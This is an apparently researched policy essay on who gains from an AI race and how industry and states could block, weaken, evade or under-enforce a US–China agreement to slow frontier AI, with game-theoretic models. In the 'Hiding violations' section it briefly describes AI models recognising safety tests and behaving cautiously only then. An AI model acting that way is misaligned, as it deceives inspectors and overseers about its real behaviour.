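Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, resembles the supplier in the table. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue. The company has also bet heavily on further growth. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about 13 times the cost of everything it sold in the quarter. A sharp fall in demand would hit Nvidia's own balance sheet first, as 艾 (2026) argues in *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了*, a Chinese commentary.

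On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. This gave investors a reason to price in a slowdown. The table shows the following Monday's share prices, taken from three reports: Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) for the American cloud companies, 郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) for Nvidia, Micron and ASML, and 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) for the Asian companies.

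| Company | Role | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designer | −3.4% at the close |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% at the close |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% at the close |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7.3% at the close |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| Amazon | Cloud company | About −1.6% in the morning |
| Meta | Buyer of chips, AI developer | About +1.4% in the morning |
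| Microsoft | Cloud company | +1.6% in the morning |
| Alphabet | Cloud company, AI developer | Almost +2% in the morning |

Nvidia's fall erased $176.6 billion of market value. If the whole fall reflected a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of a real slowdown, investors expected one to cut Nvidia's value by about a third. But Roytburg points out that oil prices, bond yields and expected interest rates were also rising that day. Those increases may explain part of the fall in chip shares, though they explain the gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta less well.

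Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that companies selling the infrastructure would lose far more from a slowdown than those buying it. The buyers could stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they have. Amazon did something similar when it cut back on warehouse construction after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged.

An agreement could save the largest technology companies a lot of money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Each company may be spending partly because the others are, in which case an agreement would let them all spend less without any of them falling behind. However, those four companies and Oracle have already committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count in *Big Tech has now committed more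 than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), and they would probably still owe much of it if AI progress slowed.

Even chip suppliers have something to gain from restraint. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against American export controls, argues that the race between Washington and Beijing has cost Nvidia, ASML, Samsung and others hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate is rough, but Nvidia does assume in its latest forecast that it will earn no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Nvidia might therefore welcome an agreement that limited only the largest training runs and reopened that market, but it would have much less reason to welcome one as strict as the Scher draft.

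### Investors

SoftBank's fall suggests how exposed an investor in a frontier laboratory can be. Such a laboratory's value depends largely on models it has not yet built, which a limit on training could delay or prevent.

Shareholders in the cloud companies worry instead that these companies are spending too much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five technology companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that fears about this spending helped to wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100. These shareholders might like an agreement that made every company spend less, even if they didn't consider safety. A pension fund with shares across the market would lose on Nvidia and perhaps gain on Alphabet, so its view of an agreement may depend more on the risk of a catastrophe than on either holding.

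### Firms behind the frontier and open-weight developers

When Amodei called for a slowdown, the technology analyst Dan Ives replied that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg reports that Ives also pointed to China, where the AI company Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, trailing firms would benefit from a slowdown they did not join.

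Developers would have different incentives under an agreement that bound them all. A trailing firm might oppose a waiting period between models because it would keep the firm behind. The same firm might support a fixed ceiling on capabilities, because it could keep improving until it caught up with the leaders.

Musk's company SpaceX builds AI models but does not lead the field, so his support for Amodei is weak evidence that a trailing developer can want restraint. It is weak because a developer who endorses a slowdown gives up little until somebody enforces it.

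Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a finding that open models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to fear regulation because they cannot recall a model once people have copied it. A rule that made them responsible for later misuse, or required them to be able to shut a model down, could end open release. Nvidia now has a stake in open release too, since it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

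An open-weight developer that earns money from applications could accept a limit on training. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) quotes Robin Li, the head of the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that foundation models, open or closed, are worthless without applications. Li was talking about where the value lies, not about treaties, but a company that believed this would lose less from a limit than one whose main product was the next model.

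### States that host, supply or broker

Rivalry between two large powers can benefit the countries they both want as partners. Carchidi and Soliman describe how the United States tried to draw the United Arab Emirates away from Chinese technology through commercial ties, including a partnership between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi firm G42. If the United States and China stopped competing for influence, a country in the UAE's position would have less bargaining power. A strict agreement might also reduce demand for the data centres it hopes to host, although a host that accepted inspectors could attract data-centre work away from countries that refused them.

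South Korea's interests are more divided. According to Tran, it produces more than 60% of the world's memory chips, which makes it a supplier to the race. But more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and American export controls have hurt that trade. Samsung and SK Hynix needed American waivers to keep supplying equipment to their Chinese factories, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. South Korea could therefore gain from less hostility between the United States and China, but lose from lower demand for chips. It tends to delay commitments to keep its options open, which Tran considers rational, and this would make it a likely holdout in treaty negotiations.

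Singapore might do better with an agreement. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a capable third state that both trust can act as certifier and mediator. A treaty would create much more of this work than a race without rules. India's influence is more in shaping the purpose of AI rules, and at the 2023 G20 summit it steered discussion towards development and inclusion. It might resist terms that kept poorer countries permanently behind. Tran studies standards, diplomacy and export controls rather than limits on frontier AI, so any prediction of how these countries would vote on such limits is a guess.

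### Governments that expect to catch up

A government that expects to close the capability gap has a reason to wait. If it signs now, the terms may preserve its rival's lead, but in two years it might negotiate as an equal. China is the obvious candidate. The Cairo Review treats DeepSeek's success and Huawei's work to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China as signs that American controls cannot hold Chinese companies back for long. Beijing could share that view and still want an agreement eventually, which would make it a holdout rather than a beneficiary of the race.

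China also has reasons to accept restraint sooner. Carchidi and Soliman see its strength in putting AI into products quickly, especially cars and other manufactured goods. A cap on the largest training runs would leave most of that business intact. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China presented a network of safety organisations that test models and work on reducing risks, according to a Cairo Review essayist who attended. This points to some official concern about safety, though a government can fund safety research and race at the same time.

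### When interests and beliefs pull apart

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in September that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", as CBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Huang may sincerely believe this, even though faster development could increase Nvidia's sales. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he has himself questioned the motives of AI leaders who warn of doom. Some leading firms might profit from regulation, but a financial motive would not make either side's claims false.

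Whether an objection is sincere affects what would resolve it. A supplier that cared only about lost sales would drop its objection if somebody compensated it. A person who thought slowing down was dangerous would keep objecting even if compensated, but might respond to evidence. Weeks earlier, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Someone who holds that view could agree in advance on what would count as losing control and what should happen then.

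The supplier's 5 in the invented table doesn't include the harm from any disaster that the race might cause. If a catastrophe would leave the supplier with −25, and the agreement would remove the risk completely, the supplier should prefer the agreement once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 10%. If the agreement only halved the risk, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. A supplier that believed him might prefer the agreement, depending on how much of the risk it thought the agreement would remove. Executives who expect to leave before any catastrophe may give the risk less weight.

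Such a supplier could still sell chips while there was no agreement, because if it stopped alone, its competitors would take the orders and most of the danger would remain. Frontier laboratories describe a similar problem. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they want a coordinated slowdown but say they cannot arrange one alone. Altman has called for American regulation and an agreement between the United States and China, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). The fact that a company keeps racing is therefore weak evidence that it prefers a race to an agreement.

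In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review complains that by 2025 he had become a staunch proponent of winning it. In September 2026, with Anthropic among the leaders, he called for a slowdown. Restraint is easier for a leader than for a follower, so Anthropic's position may have influenced him. But his call also followed alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks, which are a legitimate reason to change his mind.

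A change of position in the race can also reverse a government's preference, even if its view of the danger stays the same. In the uneven contest modelled by Roussel and colleagues, the leader wants a mutual pause and the follower does not. If the follower overtook the leader and opened up the same gap, they would swap preferences. When the two are level, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Negotiators may therefore have their best chance when the gap is small, or when neither government is sure who will lead next.

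### Why the supplier may be heard above the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with more at stake in total. When a campaign succeeds, every member of the group benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested member will therefore contribute only if its share of the extra benefit it expects its contribution to produce is worth more than the contribution itself.

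Suppose an agreement would cost one supplier $30 billion a year and be worth $100 a year to each of a billion people (the figures are invented). The public would gain $100 billion a year, more than three times the supplier's loss. If a $10 million campaign lowered the chance of an agreement by one percentage point, it would save the supplier an expected $300 million a year. A member of the public who spent an evening writing to a legislator might raise the chance by one in a billion, worth a tiny fraction of a cent a year to her.

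Avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than $100 to most people, but even if she valued it at $1 million, a one-in-a-billion effect would be worth a tenth of a cent. She holds back because her effort makes almost no difference to the outcome and she gets the same protection if others do the work. Olson thought that large groups overcome this mainly through compulsion or through benefits that only contributors receive, such as insurance for union members. Future generations, who may have the most to lose, cannot contribute at all.

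Nvidia does not have this difficulty, because it has enough at stake to pay for a campaign by itself. Smaller chip companies could leave most of the cost to Nvidia and still benefit, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small."

His argument does not imply that opponents of an agreement must win. People sometimes campaign out of conviction, regardless of how much their own contribution matters, and some interests that favor restraint are concentrated too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are few enough to coordinate, and Gonzalez reports that Altman said OpenAI was collaborating with the other two. The cloud companies could save billions if they all built less. These firms have the money to make themselves heard, but they may prefer limits that are weaker than the public would choose, or that are harder on their competitors.

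## How do those who gain from a race weaken enforcement?

An actor that gains from a race becomes a spoiler when it works to prevent or break an agreement. Before an agreement takes effect, a spoiler can block the domestic laws that the agreement needs, or weaken them until obeying them is no burden. Afterwards, it can supply violators, hide violations, or make punishment harmful to whoever has to impose it. Since no treaty on frontier AI exists yet, the evidence comes from national AI laws, American export controls and older agreements.

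### Blocking the rules at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also needs enough support at home to carry out what it promises. Putnam called the agreements that would win this support a country's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose the strictness of an AI limit runs from 0 to 10. Chinese politics would allow any limit from 4 to 8, because limits below 4 would not be worth the inspections, and American politics would allow any limit up to 7. The two governments can then agree on any limit from 4 to 7. If a campaign lowers the American maximum to 5, they can agree only on limits from 4 to 5. If it lowers the maximum to 3, no agreement is possible, even if both presidents still want one.

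A small group can block an agreement. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can stop it. Most ordinary laws, including one that would bind AI companies, need 60 votes in practice (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*), so 41 senators can stop those. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. Putnam called such a failure involuntary defection, because the government meant its promise but could not deliver it. The other side may struggle to tell this from bad faith. Opposition at home can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would accept nothing more.

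A blocking campaign can start by persuading people that restraint means losing to a rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim studied who promoted the story of an AI race between the United States and China, and why. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article in Transformer by one of the four, traces Washington's fear of falling behind to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using that fear for quite different purposes.

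| Company | How it used the race with China | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors | Fewer restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Called for more military spending on AI | A larger Pentagon budget; both won large contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Funded a website saying a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | No compulsory safety tests before release |
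| OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the 2025 federal AI plan | Faster data-centre construction, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | Warned of China building powerful AI first | Tighter export controls on chips |

Companies have used the argument well beyond AI safety. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that it was one of the main arguments against a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that the argument turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

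Whether the story is true depends on what China is doing. Transformer reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state AGI project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy research behind the Biden administration's approach to China, so not everyone who shaped the story was looking for profit.

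Talk of a race can also narrow the range of agreements that could win enough support within China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

A campaign can then make it risky for politicians to disagree. In the United States, much of the money for such campaigns passes through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, its main opponent, wants stronger safeguards. The filings in the table come from two pages of the writer Molly White's election tracker, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation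 Needed's *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Main known sources | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Its parent nonprofit, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, and Anthropic employees |

Four people gave Leading the Future $75 million, or 93% of the total. They include Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Olson expected small groups with a lot at stake, like this one, to organise well. Public First spent more than it recorded in donations, so its donation records are probably incomplete.

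Both networks also have nonprofits that need not name their donors. Leading the Future has claimed more than $140 million, including its affiliates (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*), and Public First's parent reported more than $80 million by June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Meta has put $45 million and $65 million into separate super PACs that it runs (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*).

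The donors got less for their money than they hoped. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races backed losers. In Utah, a state legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill won a state senate seat, according to Axios' *AI money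 finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

However, election results may understate the effect. White told Michigan Public that a major aim was to warn other candidates, and nobody can count the bills that legislators were too worried to introduce. Companies also lobby between elections, and in 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress. Most of this fight is about whether states may regulate AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how the same donors would respond to a treaty.

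### Weakening the rules until they cost nothing

When opponents cannot stop a rule, they can still bargain over its thresholds, exemptions and penalties. If they weaken the rule this way, almost everyone will comply, and its supporters may mistake that compliance for success.

In their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties ask states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. They were disputing the view of other scholars, who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a party can gain by cheating, and the more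 enforcement the agreement needs.

Suppose, for example, that each party's restraint of depth *d* lowers its own payoff by *d*² and raises the other party's by 10*d*. A party that cheats avoids that loss and still benefits from the other's restraint.

| Depth of the agreement | What a cheat saves | Each party's gain if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |

If a party that cheats can expect a penalty of slightly more than 4, both parties will keep an agreement of depth 2. Both would gain more from an agreement of depth 5, but neither would keep it with that penalty. An industry that persuades governments to accept weak penalties therefore limits how much any agreement can achieve, even if it never objects to the agreement itself.

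Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions at or below their 1990 level. This required no cuts, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken emissions far below that level. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing risks the same problem, because until the two sides define a reportable incident, a government can comply by reporting nothing.

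New York weakened its AI safety law, which Bores helped to write, before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies objected. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would remove the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The remaining provisions, mainly duties to report incidents and publish safeguards, still give regulators information they did not have, but a company can comply with them without changing what it planned to build.

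### Supplying those who evade the rules

A ban on a valuable product raises its price wherever the ban applies, so anyone who can get around it can profit. A middleman sets up a company in a country that is allowed to buy chips and lies about who will use them. The company then either ships the chips onward or keeps them there and rents out their computing power. The original supplier is paid either way, so it has little commercial reason to ask many questions.

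The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s working in one place at half capacity, they would reach the Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the smuggling. Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

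Renting chips is harder to stop than smuggling them because the chips don't have to cross a border illegally. A country can become a compute haven, attracting AI development by offering compute under weak rules, much as a tax haven attracts money. It has more to gain from doing so as other countries tighten their rules. Suppose ten countries share $10 billion of unregulated business equally. If nine adopt the rules and all their customers move to the tenth, its revenue rises from $1 billion to $10 billion.

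Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in Southeast Asia in this way. One of their suppliers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities are also investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips into China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. No court has ruled on these suspicions.

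On 19 November 2026 the United States brought rented chips under its export controls. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already serving these companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

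"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At half capacity, they would reach the Scher ceiling in a month and could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. The rule is therefore much looser than the treaty draft, but it still prevents a Chinese laboratory from renting the tens of thousands of chips that a current frontier model requires.

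It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese companies. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad but was still assessing it. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Companies that want the rule relaxed and officials who want credit for it both have a reason to exaggerate the effect.

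These controls serve one side of a rivalry and do not enforce a treaty. China never agreed to them and has no duty to help. A treaty that Beijing wanted would give its police and customs officers a reason to stop smugglers, so private firms might evade it less often than they evade the controls now. Cheating by the Chinese state would be a different problem, and smuggling figures are of little use in predicting it. The controls could also make a treaty harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' model, widening the capability gap makes the follower less willing to join a mutual pause.

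### Hiding violations

A violator can keep its activity below the level at which a rule applies, put it under another company's name, or comply only during inspections. The first two are still possible under the November rule. It counts chips in linked data centres together, so an operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among sites that appear unconnected. The new licensing requirement for data centres also depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. American law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove it, which is difficult when the chips pass through a long chain of resellers. To reduce this problem, the rule requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify who is using the chips.

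In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The cars were certified, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave cautiously when it detected a safety test. Some models already recognise tests, so inspectors might struggle to prove that the developer intended this behaviour. How reliably inspectors could detect hidden training or chips is a technical question, but politicians set the inspectors' legal access, budget and independence, and the industry can lobby those politicians.

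### Making punishment too costly

Even a violation that everyone can see may go unpunished. If the violator is an important customer of companies in the punishing country, those companies lose business when their government imposes sanctions. They ask for delays or exemptions, the violator learns to expect these concessions, and the threat of sanctions no longer deters it.

Harsher sanctions can weaken deterrence when they would also hurt the punishing government's own companies, because the government becomes less likely to use them. Suppose a violator gains 4 from cheating and the sanction would impose a loss of 10. The threat deters as long as the chance of punishment is above 40%. At 50%, the violator expects to lose 5, so it complies. If the government doubles the sanction to 20, but the harm to its own companies cuts the chance of punishment to 15%, the violator expects to lose only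 3, so it cheats.

In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, because it had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon had to halt its main operations. President Trump then said he was working to get it back into business, and pointed out that it bought many of its parts from American firms. By July his administration had replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine, money held in reserve against further violations, and outside monitors, which allowed American companies to supply ZTE again.

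Chip controls have run into the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips. Nvidia and Oracle, which stood to lose sales, were among those unhappy with the rules, according to the AI Now Institute. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. It formally abolished most of them in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The administration also advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). Such an arrangement gives the government a financial reason to keep the sales going. Phenomenal World (2025), a journal of political economy, attributes the wider shift partly to American technology companies' search for growth abroad.

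Fear of damaging relations with China can have the same effect as lobbying. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes export rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the one on remote access. The dispute may explain this arrangement, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen before, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

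### Can a theory of civil wars help?

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced a theory of spoilers based on attempts to end civil wars. He defined spoilers as leaders and factions who thought a peace settlement threatened their power, worldview or interests, and who used violence to wreck it. He argued that peacemakers often failed because they misjudged what kind of spoiler they faced. The AI examples in the last column are hypothetical.

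| Type | What it wants | Stedman's response | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something specific, such as security or recognition | Inducement: meet the demand if the other parties can live with it | A state that will join if it can keep its civilian data centres |
| Greedy | As much as the costs and risks allow | Socialisation: set standards of behaviour, and reward or punish accordingly | A supplier that asks for another exemption after each one it gets |
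| Total | Complete power, whatever the cost | Coercion: use force, or go ahead without it | A government committed to dominance through superintelligence |

Stedman used the term "departing train" for going ahead without a spoiler. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm and boycotted the 1993 election. The United Nations held the election anyway, and the movement gradually lost its supporters.

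Of his ideas, the warning about greedy spoilers probably applies best to AI agreements. A concession that would satisfy a limited spoiler shows a greedy one that obstruction works, so negotiators should make concessions conditional on behaviour and be able to withdraw them.

Stedman's "departing train" strategy, in which a peace settlement goes ahead without the faction that refuses to join, applies less well to AI. The Khmer Rouge became weaker outside the settlement, but a state with its own chips and researchers might become stronger if its rivals slowed down and it did not. The strategy would work better against a small compute haven that depended on imported chips. Stedman also assumed that outside peacemakers could put pressure on every faction. No outside authority has comparable power over the United States and China, although either government could put such pressure on its own companies.

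Opponents of AI rules also mostly use lawful means and act before there is an agreement to break, whereas Stedman's spoilers used violence against settlements. His types depend on motives, which are hard to see from outside. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major later argued that opportunity matters more than type, because factions become more ambitious when the balance of power allows it. If they are right, negotiators should spend less effort classifying a company or government and more on limiting what it could gain by obstruction.

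### When lobbying is a reasonable objection

Calling opponents spoilers can also be a way to avoid answering their arguments. Transformer's article accepts that some people who warn of a race with China are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The companies that protested against the 2025 licensing system had money at stake, but allied governments protested too, and a rule that alienates the countries whose help it needs may be a bad rule. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, told an Axios event in 2025 that the most advanced chips should be controlled, but that it was good for the rest of the world to build on American technology. Amodei disagreed and called selling such chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Both positions suited the speakers' companies, but both have serious arguments behind them.

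People who want stricter rules also have interests. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting policies that would help its own business. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has found accounts originating in China that used its models for apparently covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI. OpenAI has its own stake in that debate, and foreign support for an argument does not make the argument wrong. On the other side, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), citing WIRED, notes that a group backed by technology figures has paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

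Arguing openly against a rule can improve it, for example by exposing a threshold that would catch harmless work, but evading it secretly cannot, because others then lack the information to judge whether the objection was right. Political spending complicates this distinction. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, and argues that spending on this scale drowns out other people's concerns even when it is legal.

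Legislators can test an objection by offering a rule that meets it. Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of many different state laws. Congress could propose a national framework as strict as the toughest state law. If the network's main concern is inconsistency, it should be willing to support that proposal. If it refused, it would have to defend its objection to the strictness itself.

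## What could hold parties to an agreement that no one can enforce from above?

No court or police force can make the United States or China obey an AI treaty. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies because it is in its own interest. The most obvious reason to comply is the threat that cheating would restart the race.

### The threat of a renewed race

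The bakers could not keep a promise to close on a single Sunday because each did better by opening, but they face the same choice every week. Each can announce that she will close as long as the other does, and will open every Sunday after the first breach. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. Cheating gains a baker 1 in the first week (4 instead of 3) and loses her 1 in every later week (2 instead of 3), so she keeps the agreement if each week matters to her at least half as much as the week before.

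The threat is believable because a baker whose rival opens every Sunday has no reason to stay closed. But carrying it out hurts both bakers, so after a breach both would gain by returning to the agreement, and a baker who expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Under a milder plan, tit for tat, each baker does whatever the other did last time. This does less damage after a misunderstanding, but the shorter punishment also deters less.

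Some Cold War bargains could be enforced by each side's threat to respond in kind. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example that a state might leave its rival's spy satellites alone for fear of losing its own. He also describes the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty as plainly self-enforcing, since either superpower could easily tell if the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and could then resume its own.

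A race to build AI adds a shared danger of disaster, which makes the threat of a renewed race more frightening. It also adds the possibility that one side wins outright, which could make the threat empty.

### A race with a shared risk of disaster

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow AI to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The firms in their model can watch each other and respond at every moment, unlike the states in Roussel and colleagues' one-shot model. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

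Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, and a firm's capability is its total development so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger lasts until the threshold catches up, even if development stops.

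Before any disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. Equal progress therefore raises both firms' profits. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. A firm that races develops at speed 1, while one that paces develops at speed *g*, which keeps it level with the safety threshold.

Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their own illustrations, and suppose the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), or 0.5. The value of pacing, as a multiple of present profits, is then

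1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard has the same effect as extra discounting:

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 / (2 + hazard).

If one firm raced and the other kept pacing anyway, the racer's profits would grow at 1.5, and racing would be worth 1 / (1.5 + hazard) to it.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, the firms discount at 30% a year, a value of 0.4 equals four years of present profits, and a hazard of 0.7 is about 7% a year. The table's figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

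| Hazard | Both pace | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.7 (7% a year) | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.370 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

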